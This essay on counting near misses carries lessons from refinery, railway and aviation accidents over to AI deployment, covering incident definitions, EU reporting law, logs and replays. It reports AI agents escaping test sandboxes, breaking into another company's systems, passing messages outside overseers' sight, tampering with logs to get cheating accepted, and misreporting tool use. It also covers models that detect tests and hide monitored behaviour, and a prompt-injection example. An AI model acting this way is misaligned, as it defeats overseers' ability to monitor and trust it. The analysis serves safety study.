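The reports also missed most of the close approaches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, generally defines a near midair collision as aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other. Its database listed 30 of these near the airport between 1987 and March 2021, fewer than radar would find in an average six months. Some pilots may have had no reason to report, because they could see the other aircraft and were keeping clear of it.

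Data from airliners' collision-avoidance systems was reassuring for a different reason. Over five years, pilots near the airport received 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257 on this measure. But the system does not give these instructions to a descending jet below 900 feet, because they would often be false alarms so close to the ground. The collision happened below that height, so the ranking left out the most dangerous part of the approach.

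### Who had the data, and why the route stayed

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization had access to nearly all of these sources but had not used the radar data to track how close aircraft came to each other or how often helicopters flew too high. On the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 49% of helicopter flights exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Another FAA system automatically flagged 874 potentially risky encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classed none of them as a near midair collision.

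Others involved had less information. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, saw its own pilots' reports and summaries shared across the industry, which arrived three to six months late, but it did not see the radar data. The Army did not take part in the sharing scheme and had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Helicopter crews often never learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit. When one helicopter operator found out, it changed its procedures.

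Controllers in the airport's tower understood the danger without this analysis. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that section of Route 4. The proposal was not adopted, and members recalled that senior managers did not explain why. The group also asked for warnings on the helicopter chart at places with a high risk of conflict. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" are for ground movements and are not part of the specification for that type of chart. FAA rules required a review of the chart every year, but the agency could not produce a record of one.

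Meanwhile, the tower's controllers grew used to the risk. They handled rising traffic with what they called a "make it work" attitude and came to rely routinely on visual separation. Each safe flight may have made the arrangement look sounder than it was, much as near misses reassured participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. Some FAA staff also told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

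The NTSB put the FAA's placement of the route first in its statement of probable cause, along with the agency's failure to review the route and act on recommendations. It also named the reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the overloaded tower, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. It called for an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of these encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. It also called for the yearly chart reviews to take place and for new helicopter routes to be vertically separated from landing aircraft.

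The FAA had already removed the section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, less than seven weeks after the collision and nearly twelve years after the near miss that prompted the controllers' proposal.

### The wrong events, or the right events and no action

These accidents involved two kinds of failure. Sometimes managers tracked events that had little to do with the danger, as BP's did when they relied on injury rates. In other cases, such as the North Sea near miss and the controllers' proposal, someone recorded the right events but nobody with the power to change things acted.

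Missing information and a failure to act on it need different remedies. If BP's managers had relied only on injury data, a count of overfilled towers and leaks could have corrected their view of the risk. But BP already had the 2002 study and the 2003 audit, so a new count would have helped much less. The public database that the NTSB wants would make it harder for the FAA to overlook a dangerous route, but it would not require anyone to move the route.

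A target to halve the 390 monthly encounters could have led the FAA to repeat the crane yard's mistake with the light loads. Controllers could have met it by spacing out the helicopters that passed nearly a mile from a jet, without changing anything for the few that crossed the approach to runway 33. Removing the section of Route 4 would have eliminated most of the risk of this particular collision but barely changed the total, because only about 7% of landings from the south used runway 33.

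### Warnings that came to nothing

All of this evidence comes from places where disasters happened, and this selection bias makes it misleading about how well warnings predict disasters. Accident investigators don't examine refineries that had an alarming audit but never exploded.

Suppose ten of 1,000 refineries explode, and investigators find that nine of the ten had received serious warnings. Whether such warnings help predict explosions depends on how common they were among the 990 refineries that didn't explode.

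| | Warnings are common | Warnings are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Exploded, with warnings | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Did not explode, with warnings | 891 of 990 | 99 of 990 |
| Chance of explosion with warnings | 1% | 8.3% |
| Chance of explosion without warnings | 1% | 0.1% |

The ten investigation reports would read the same in both cases. In the first, the warnings don't help predict which refinery will explode. In the second, a refinery with warnings is more than seventy times as likely to explode as one without, but 99 of the 108 refineries with warnings still don't explode.

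Choosing an airport to study because it had a collision also inflates estimates of danger. Radar recorded 348 encounters within 500 feet near Washington in a period that included one collision. That is about one collision per 350 encounters, but the true chance per encounter could be much lower. If 100 airports each had 350 such encounters and the true chance was 1 in 35,000, we would expect one collision among them all. Anyone who studied only the airport where it happened would estimate the chance at 1 in 350, which is 100 times too high.

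Hindsight adds to the problem, because people who know how an accident happened can pick out the reports that fit. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports related to the airport's airspace in eleven years, and 90 of them, about one in 1,900, described close calls between helicopters and airplanes. Before the collision, an analyst would have had to choose those 90 over reports about every other danger.

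Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, called the collision "100% preventable" and said that for years nobody had listened (KION). Moving the route would surely have prevented it. It is less clear whether the FAA should have known to move this route ahead of others, but the controllers' proposal is good evidence that it should have. They singled out the route years before the collision, so hindsight can't explain their choice. But we don't know how many similar proposals the FAA has turned down at airports that never had a collision.

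An event three months after the collision shows how much an accident changes what people notice. On 1 May 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other near the same airport, and the controller told the airliner to abandon its landing. Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport* covers the investigation. By distance alone, this encounter was similar to those that had happened about 13 times a day before the collision, although in many of those the pilots may have been keeping each other in sight.

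### What a comparison group would add

To learn how well warnings predict accidents, investigators would need to study similar sites that had no accident just as thoroughly. The CSB read more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews about Texas City. A search that thorough would turn up a damning memo at most large refineries. OSHA had inspected the Texas City refinery several times before the explosion without recognising the danger of a catastrophe. Afterwards its inspectors looked harder and found 301 violations of the most serious kind, though the refinery had become no more dangerous.

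The Texas City refinery had 29 other process units under the same managers, which could have served as a partial comparison group, but OSHA did not inspect any of them comprehensively after the explosion. Those inspections could have shown whether the unit that exploded was in much worse condition than the rest, or whether the warnings applied to the whole site and so couldn't have been used to predict which unit would fail. Two more serious accidents at the refinery within months suggest that the problems were widespread. The CSB also collected five years of data on earlier start-ups, which could show how often operators had let the liquid rise too high without an accident.

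Analysts could use existing radar data to count encounters within 500 feet at every airport with helicopter routes, divide by the number of flights, and see whether Washington stood out. After the collision, the FAA analysed helicopter routes at other airports but left out Washington. Even a full comparison would show only whether Washington had unusually many close encounters. It could not show how well such encounters predict collisions between airliners and helicopters, because those collisions are too rare.

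Some investigation findings don't need a comparison group. A scale drawing of the two flight paths would have shown that 75 feet was too little space between a helicopter and a landing jet, even if no pilot had ever filed a report. A drum that vents flammable liquid into the open air near occupied trailers is also clearly dangerous, whether or not anyone has reported a problem with it. An investigation can establish how an accident happened, and therefore which safeguard would have stopped it, far more reliably than it can establish how often the same warnings are not followed by an accident.

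## What is recorded as a near miss in AI deployment

Measuring how often warnings are not followed by harm requires counting the harmless events too. People who deploy AI systems do not yet agree on which events to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that as of July 2025 there was no consensus on what an AI "incident" is.

### Naming the harm and the safeguard

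A hypothetical ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls by urgency. One night the system gives a low rank to a call about a man having a heart attack, but he survives unharmed. A useful record of this near miss would include both the potential harm (his death) and what prevented it.

A rule built into the software might move any caller who mentions chest pain to the top of the queue. If that fails, a dispatcher might read the transcript and overrule the ranking. If the dispatcher misses the error too, the ambulance will arrive late, but a neighbour with a defibrillator might already have restarted the patient's heart. The service still has the dispatcher as a backup when the rule catches the error, but it has no safeguards left by the time the neighbour steps in.

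Suppose the system misranks 200 life-threatening calls a year. In an ordinary year, the built-in rule catches 150 of them, and dispatchers catch 45 of the other 50. The remaining five patients wait too long. On average, one of them dies and the other four survive by luck. The table compares this with a year in which the service has improved the rule, and a year in which dispatchers have come to trust the ranking and catch only 60% of the errors that reach them.

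| | Ordinary year | Better built-in rule | Less careful dispatchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls misranked | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Caught by the rule | 150 | 190 | 150 |
| Caught by a dispatcher | 45 | 9 | 30 |
| Late, but the patient is unharmed | 4 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| All near misses | 199 | 199.8 | 196 |

The number of near misses is nearly the same in all three years, but expected deaths range from 0.2 to 4. Near misses fall slightly when the dispatchers become less careful, because three more of the errors end in death. A manager who recorded what stopped each error would notice that dispatchers were catching only 30, down from 45, of the 50 calls that reached them.

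*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that repeated satisfactory use can make people rely on an AI system more than its performance justifies, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this overreliance. It cites experiments in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations. But it is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common overreliance is in real deployments.

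### Hazards, incidents and near harm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classifies AI events by whether they caused harm. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The paper classifies near misses as hazards.

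The definition of a hazard also covers features of a system's design, training or setting, even if no near miss has occurred. If the ambulance service trained its system only on calls from fluent English speakers, that could be a hazard before anyone called. A count of hazards would therefore mix near misses with dangerous conditions, much as the reports from Mckay's construction site mixed flying objects with missing face shields.

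The OECD's definition of an incident also covers a very broad range of harms, including breach of copyright and damage to a company's reputation. The total number of hazards could therefore fall because developers had become more careful about copyright, even if the risk to life had not changed. The narrower category of "serious AI hazard" is closer to a high-potential near miss, since it covers events that could plausibly have killed someone. But it also includes events that could have led to serious breaches of intellectual property rights.

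The OECD's definition also sets no threshold for "plausibly", whereas America's nuclear regulator sets one for its precursors. Two people could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same AI failure counts.

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive of publicly reported AI failures, has a narrower rule. Its editors record both harm and "near harm" as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines near harm as a chain of events that could readily have produced harm if something outside the system had not intervened. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard then worked as designed.

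This rule is sensible for a public archive, because a popular chatbot's filters might block thousands of dangerous requests a day, far too many for editors to write up. But it excludes the events that would show how much a system depends on its safeguards. If British railways counted near misses this way, they would leave out every train that automatic brakes stopped after it passed a red signal. The record would then greatly understate how dangerous a fault in those brakes would be.

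The rule is also hard to apply when the safeguard is a person. Atherton and McGregor count a bank employee who stops a customer from paying a scammer as an outside intervention, but they say an AI system can include its human operators and the organisation's workflow. A dispatcher whose job is to check the ranking could therefore be part of the system or independent of it. In the invented ambulance service, whether 45 events a year count as near harm depends on how the dispatcher is classified.

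The database's editors usually leave out errors that never get beyond testing and demonstrations of unexploited security weaknesses. They can instead file a weakness as an "issue", meaning a possible harm that has yet to occur or be detected. This keeps hypothetical dangers separate from real events. A developer could therefore find a lethal fault the day before launch without adding to the incident count, even though the same fault would probably have caused an incident a week later.

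The word "incident" can mislead because sources define it differently. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes an aviation incident as an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident, such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. If the fire burns someone, it is an accident. Under the OECD's definition, the fire would be a hazard if it involved an AI system and did no harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* uses "incident" for both harmful events and near misses. A claim that AI incidents have fallen could therefore refer to harm, near misses or both.

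### What European law requires

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident involving those systems to national authorities. A provider is generally the organisation that developed the system or sells it under its own name. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms, which include death, so it doesn't require providers to report near misses.

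The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement of people's rights or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

The next table applies the three sets of rules to the misranked heart attack, assuming that the ambulance system counts as high-risk.

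| After the call is misranked | OECD | AI Incident Database | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The built-in rule corrects it | Hazard | Usually not an incident | No report required |
| A dispatcher corrects it | Hazard | Unclear | No report required |
| A neighbour saves the patient | Hazard | Near harm | No report required |
| The call was an old recording used in a test | Hazard, if the error could recur in live use | Usually not an incident | No report required |
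| The patient dies | Serious incident | Incident | Report within ten days |

In the ordinary year, the authorities would receive a report about the death but none about the 199 near misses. Their records, like the Dutch accident database that Bellamy used, could show which causes recur among the worst events, but not whether the same causes appear in harmless ones.

The European Commission says the duty is meant to detect risks early. It can do so if the first death reveals a fault that would have killed people elsewhere. The provider must investigate, assess the risk, take corrective action, and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. That is a stronger response than most near misses receive in industry. But it comes after somebody has been harmed, and the four cases each year in which a patient escaped harm by luck could have revealed the same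 fault sooner.

The count of reports will also be an incomplete measure of harm. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because European law on medical devices has its own reporting rules, so a patient's death caused by such a device would not appear among the Article 73 reports. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that providers under the exclusive supervision of the EU's AI Office must now report directly to that office. National authorities must pass their own reports to the Commission, so it should still be possible to combine the two sets.

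It is not entirely clear when the duty to report serious incidents began. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists it as in force since 2 August 2026. But a package of amendments took effect six days earlier, and according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) it delays the obligations on many high-risk systems until 2027 or 2028. Few reports in the first year could mean that there was little harm, or that many providers believed they didn't yet have to comply.

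General-purpose models have separate reporting timelines if they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists timelines similar to those for high-risk systems, plus a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The provider must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

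These breaches include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This category can include events that have hurt nobody, since thieves might never use the weights they copy. If the danger is that criminals will use the model to attack a power grid, the theft is a precursor. But an attempted theft that the company's defences stopped may not count as a breach. In that case, a regulator would not learn about defences that nearly failed.

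### What the public record contains

The public record comes mostly from the news. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, with 4,743 reports about them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later counted more than 1,200 incidents in the database, 279 of them added since the start of 2025.

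Near misses make up a small part of this record. In an early classification of 100 incidents, published by the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Harmful events outnumbered near misses by nearly three to one, whereas Heinrich's ratio was 300 harmless accidents for every 30 injuries. Journalists have less reason to write about a failure that hurt nobody, and often they never hear of it, so these figures don't mean that AI failures usually hurt someone.

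The growth of the database doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous either, because more people use AI each year and journalists may also write about it more. The count also depends on a few people. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent in a single report while a handful had sent in hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors. The number of new incidents recorded would probably fall if two of them took a year off.

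Editors also decide how many events make one incident. Atherton and McGregor allow a coordinated campaign to be a single record and advise against adding one for every post, image or target. Editors can still create separate records for events within the campaign that are useful on their own. A scam that reached 10,000 people might therefore count as one incident, while two unrelated chatbot errors count as two. This works well for people looking for examples, but it makes the number of incidents a poor measure of how often AI systems fail.

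The database's submission form has fields for the system's developer and deployer, the harmed parties and the date of the harm, but not for how much people used the system. Without that figure, nobody can turn the incident count into a rate. Suppose a chatbot has five recorded incidents in a year with 10 million conversations, and eight the next year with 40 million. The count rises by 60% even though the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 incidents per million conversations.

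The OECD's own monitor has similar limits, because as of 2025 it found incidents and hazards by searching news stories from well-known outlets. To improve reporting, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) cuts a list of 88 possible questions about an event to 29, seven of them mandatory. The 88 fell into eight groups, covering matters such as the harm, the industry, the data and the type of model, but no group is devoted to exposure or to the safeguard that stopped the event. Perset and colleagues suggest that particular regulators may want to add questions about causes and mitigations. Researchers would need those answers to compare the causes of near misses and serious harm, as Wright did for railways.

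News stories also rarely explain what went wrong inside a system. The database's editors have tried to fill this gap by collecting official responses from the organisations involved, but Richards and colleagues found responses for only 48 of the 962 incidents, and for 5.8% of new incidents since that effort began. They conclude that the database has fallen short of its original aim of helping developers avoid repeating each other's technical mistakes.

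A fuller investigation can reveal organisational and cultural risks as well as technical ones. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including all three kinds, in the first crash where an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. He could do this because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings, which is rare for other AI incidents.

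But one crash can't show whether vehicles with more close calls go on to have more crashes. To test that, researchers would need the miles driven, the close calls and the crashes for the same vehicles, preferably with separate figures for motorways and city streets. Road type matters because a fleet that moved from city streets to motorways might have fewer close calls per mile and more severe crashes, even if its software hadn't changed.

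### Counting from logs

Companies that deploy AI can use their own software to record what a system does, so they don't have to rely on the news. This matters most for AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or changing files. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a separate program, rather than the model itself, decide whether to allow each action. They also recommend recording, for every executed action, the evidence the model used, how uncertain it was and which rule permitted the action.

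Suppose an agent that handles a company's email reads a message with hidden instructions to send confidential contracts to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. The agent tries to send the contracts, but a separate program blocks it because the address is outside the company. If the log also covers blocked actions, the company has a record of the near miss even if no employee noticed anything. The record shows the hazard class (from what the agent tried to do), the safeguard that stopped it and the exposure, measured as the number of emails the agent handled that month.

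Logs are much less useful for finding errors that look like ordinary work. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many serious AI failures are plausible enough for people to overlook, or arise from several components that each seem to be working. The ambulance system's log would show that it ranked the man's call low, but not that the ranking was wrong. To find the error, someone would have to compare the rankings with what the ambulance crews found, just as an airline has to ask its pilots why an approach was too fast.

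Repeated events can also distort the count. Some agents keep a memory of earlier sessions, and an attacker can plant a false instruction in it that affects later sessions. If the agent then tries to send out contracts 100 times and the separate program blocks every attempt, the log contains 100 near misses with one cause. They are weak evidence that the safeguard is reliable, because they all came from the same attack. Deleting the false instruction would stop these near misses but might leave the agent just as vulnerable to the next attack.

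Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor AI systems in use, verify claims about them or enforce limits, and judged that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. He made most of these ratings alone, but a second person also rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating for five. Ansari also found that the tools work only if the organisation running the system cooperates and its users aren't highly skilled attackers. A company that wanted a low near-miss count could therefore keep poor logs, just as a port manager could discourage reports. Monitoring every request also reveals far more about users than monitoring a model's training does.

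### Borrowing from aviation

Much of the case for AI incident reporting rests on a comparison with airlines. McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database partly on aviation's public records of accidents and incidents. He writes that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and credits shared records with part of the improvement. Richards and colleagues also attribute much of aviation's progress to shared databases, but they cite McGregor for this claim, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

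No one can tell from the 81-fold fall alone how much the databases contributed. McGregor links the fall to decades of improvement in safety systems and training. Airlines may have learned about some of the necessary changes from shared records, but they could have made others without those records. To measure the databases' contribution, researchers would have to trace particular changes to particular reports and estimate how many deaths each change prevented.

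McGregor also gives a hypothetical example of how a company might use the AI database. Someone preparing to launch automatic translation at a social network searches for "translate" and finds a case in which police arrested a man after software translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". The company could then label its translations as machine-generated. A report could plausibly lead to a safeguard this way, but a label is a weak safeguard because it helps only if the reader notices it and doubts the translation. McGregor doesn't claim that any company had prevented harm this way. His early evidence of success was that accounting firms, consultancies, law firms and researchers had asked to collaborate.

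Later proposals describe similar potential benefits. OECD's *Name it to tame it* argues that policymakers can write better rules to prevent incidents if they know which types occur and how often. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* lists other uses for reports, such as discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate risk. An insurer would need to know the exposure as well as the number of incidents, and a developer testing a safeguard would need to know how often it had failed.

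None of these works measures whether reporting has reduced harm from AI. The closest evidence is a study by Feffer and colleagues, cited by Richards and colleagues, in which undergraduates on a machine-learning course understood AI harms better and felt more urgency about them after using the database. The study doesn't show whether they went on to build safer systems. Woodier found a similar lack of evidence in patient safety.

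## Conditions for applying the industrial evidence to AI deployment

No one has measured whether reporting AI failures prevents harm, so companies that deploy AI have to judge how far the evidence from mines, railways and factories applies to them. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that manages other firms' records, and the serious harm is permanently losing a client's records. After a year of repairs, near misses per 1,000 tasks fall from 10 to 5. But the company wins new clients, so the number of tasks rises from 1 million to 4 million. It also gives the agent access to more systems while staff check its work less carefully, so the chance of serious harm per near miss rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000.

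| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 4 million | ×4 |
| Near misses per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 5 | ×0.5 |
| Near misses | 10,000 | 20,000 | ×2 |
| Chance of harm per near miss | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | ×3 |
| Expected harmful events | 0.1 | 0.6 | ×6 |

The company can truthfully announce that it has halved its near-miss rate, even though expected harm is six times as high. It may not see the increase in its losses, because the second year still has a 55% chance of passing without one. To bring expected harm back to 0.1 at the new scale, the company would have to cut near misses to about 0.8 per 1,000 tasks.

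These figures are compatible with the reduction claim. If the rate had stayed at 10 per 1,000, the second year's expected harm could have been 1.2 events, so the repairs may have prevented half of that harm. But if the repairs removed only harmless near misses, as better hooks for light loads did in the crane yard, they prevented no serious harm. The remaining near misses would then be more dangerous on average, which would explain part of the rise from 1 to 3 in 100,000.

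Expected harm here is the number of tasks, times the near misses per task, times the chance of harm per near miss. A fall in logged near misses is good evidence of a fall in harm only if near misses really became rarer and the other two numbers didn't rise enough to cancel the gain. That depends on six conditions:

- The near miss and the harm share a hazard class.
- Detection does not depend on a choice to report.
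- The company knows the exposure.
- The fix removes the cause of the near misses and not merely their visibility.
- The system and its uses stay stable long enough to learn from.
- The safeguards do not all fail together.

### Near misses of the same kind as the harm

Roof falls made up most of the near misses that American mines reported but caused few of the deaths. The most common errors in AI systems may likewise not be the ones that cause serious harm. A chatbot may get both a recipe and a drug dose wrong, but only the wrong dose is likely to kill someone.

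*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the other nine changed less, a difference that a single total would have hidden.

Incidents in the same hazard class must share a route to harm as well as a kind of behaviour. One kind of behaviour is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Preventing this would make the model more honest about its work but no less likely to get a drug dose wrong.

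Different failures may share causes more often in AI than in a factory, because the same trained model produces all of the system's behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools during training, and that the training had reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this may have made similar behaviour more likely in the test. If so, the minor misbehaviour in training and the break-in had a common cause, which sprained ankles and explosions in a factory usually do not.

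### Detection without reports

Workers often don't report near misses that might get them blamed, but a company with full logs of what its AI system did can search the logs without asking anyone. OpenAI's researchers found calculator hacking in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, though a user who got the right answer would have had no reason to complain.

Automatic searches still miss a lot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure excludes undetected incidents, so the monitors probably missed a larger share of the total. OpenAI's main sample also left out its Enterprise customers, software that other companies build on its models, its coding agent, and conversations with attached files. Errors in some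 of that work could be especially harmful.

An agent can also interfere with the record. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to get the test's scorer to accept cheating. A log is therefore much more useful if the agent cannot change it.

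Outsiders still depend on the company to show them its logs. METR's report (2026) describes how three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a partial substitute for such access. Forecasts of misbehaviour based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to check whether a company has halved its near misses.

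### Knowing the exposure

Mine operators record the hours people work, so researchers could adjust for each mine's size. AI companies can count exactly how many tasks their systems perform, but public records of AI incidents usually omit this number.

The unit a company uses to measure exposure also matters. Williams and colleagues note that an agent may use its tools hundreds of times in a single task. Suppose an agent used to take 10 actions per task and now takes 200, and near misses rise from 10 to 40 per 1,000 tasks. The rate per task has quadrupled, but the rate per action has fallen by 80%. Either rate gives the right total if the company multiplies it by the matching exposure, but a company could publish whichever looks better.

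Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or spreads across many deployments of one model, counts as one incident or many. The answer depends on the purpose of the count. A company estimating expected harm should count every event, since each could do damage. If it wants to know how many different faults there are, it should group events with the same cause.

### Whether the fix removed the cause

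A port manager can lower the number of reports by discouraging people from making them. AI companies can unintentionally do something similar when they train a model against a monitor. Researchers have found that this can teach the model to hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect rather than stop it.

A repaired model may also behave well only when it recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that test results could then fail to predict behaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real users. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real users.

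In tests of whether a model would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but it might, so a low near-miss count in those tests is weak evidence about its behaviour in deployment.

OpenAI's researchers got closer to real use by replaying real conversations with an older model. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use.

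*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison for a model called Beam. On its developer's safety prompts, Beam mentioned being tested about as often as it did in deployment, except when the prompts tried to trick it into breaking its rules. But this measure misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

Replay also lets a company test a particular fix. Investigators couldn't refill the tower at Texas City to see whether a working alarm would have prevented the explosion, but an AI company can restart an agent many times from just before a near miss, changing one thing at a time. Suppose an agent tried to delete a live database, and the company replays the event under three conditions.

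| Condition | Replays | Attempts to delete | Successful deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Warning added to the instructions | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Password that works only on test data | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

The warning cuts the number of attempted deletions by 90%. The restricted password doesn't change that number but makes the attempts harmless, much as automatic brakes stop a train that passes a red signal. A company that judged the two measures by the number of attempts would prefer the warning, although only the password prevents every deletion.

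This works only if the replay resembles the original event. An agent's next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed, and running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to study. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate the missing systems. Given one real and one simulated ending, a judging model labelled the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time with the basic setup and 49.5% with all their improvements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The agent in the replay might still detect differences that the judge missed.

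A repair can close the routes that AI agents used without changing whatever led them to look for those routes, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Before the break-in, agents had used an internal server to leave each other messages and reach the internet, neither of which the company had enabled. After the server failed on 4 July, engineers blocked one route of attack, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the messages. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to assess whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

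### New models, new uses and new attacks

Mine operators can learn from several years of records because a mine's rock and machines change slowly. AI systems change much faster. For example, OpenAI's study covered four models deployed between August 2025 and March 2026.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examined how much an old program's record can tell us about its replacement. Suppose the old program fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and an assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse. Without further evidence, the expected chance of failure for the new program could be as high as

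1 − c(1 − p)

If p is 1 in 10,000 and c is 99%, the result is about 1 in 100, a hundred times worse than the old program. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% chance that the new program is worse. The assessor hasn't said how much worse it could be, so the formula assumes that it would always fail. A single successful trial would rule out that case, so the formula is far too pessimistic for a tested product. But it shows that a good record for the old system provides little assurance unless there is also evidence about the new one.

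The researchers assumed that the replacement would do the same job in the same conditions, as when a nuclear plant replaces its emergency shutdown system. AI companies rarely keep conditions so constant, because people give a better model harder tasks and more access.

Data from a replaced model can still be useful, though. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour at least as well on average as OpenAI's replays did, partly because many rates had barely changed. But new problems can also appear, as calculator hacking did with GPT-5.1. The replays predicted a calculator hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the true rate, mainly because the simulated setup didn't match the real one. Misbehaviour also varied a lot over time while the same model was in use, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model's instructions.

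A busy company can quickly measure a new model's near-miss rate. With 4 million tasks a year and 5 near misses per 1,000 tasks, the invented company would see about 385 near misses in a week, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. It can't estimate the chance of harm per near miss so quickly, because it expects only 0.6 harmful events a year. If it replaces its model every few months, it will have to guess that chance for each new model.

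Attackers cause a different kind of instability because, unlike a falling load, they respond to a barrier by trying something else. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how attackers spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking messages and use the model's refusals as hints. Each refusal is a near miss for the company, but it also helps the attacker choose what to try next. Once the attacker has changed methods, last month's near misses may come from an attack that nobody uses any more.

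### Safeguards and copies that fail together

Safeguards that share a weakness, such as two alarms on one power supply, protect less than they would if they failed independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always coincide, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

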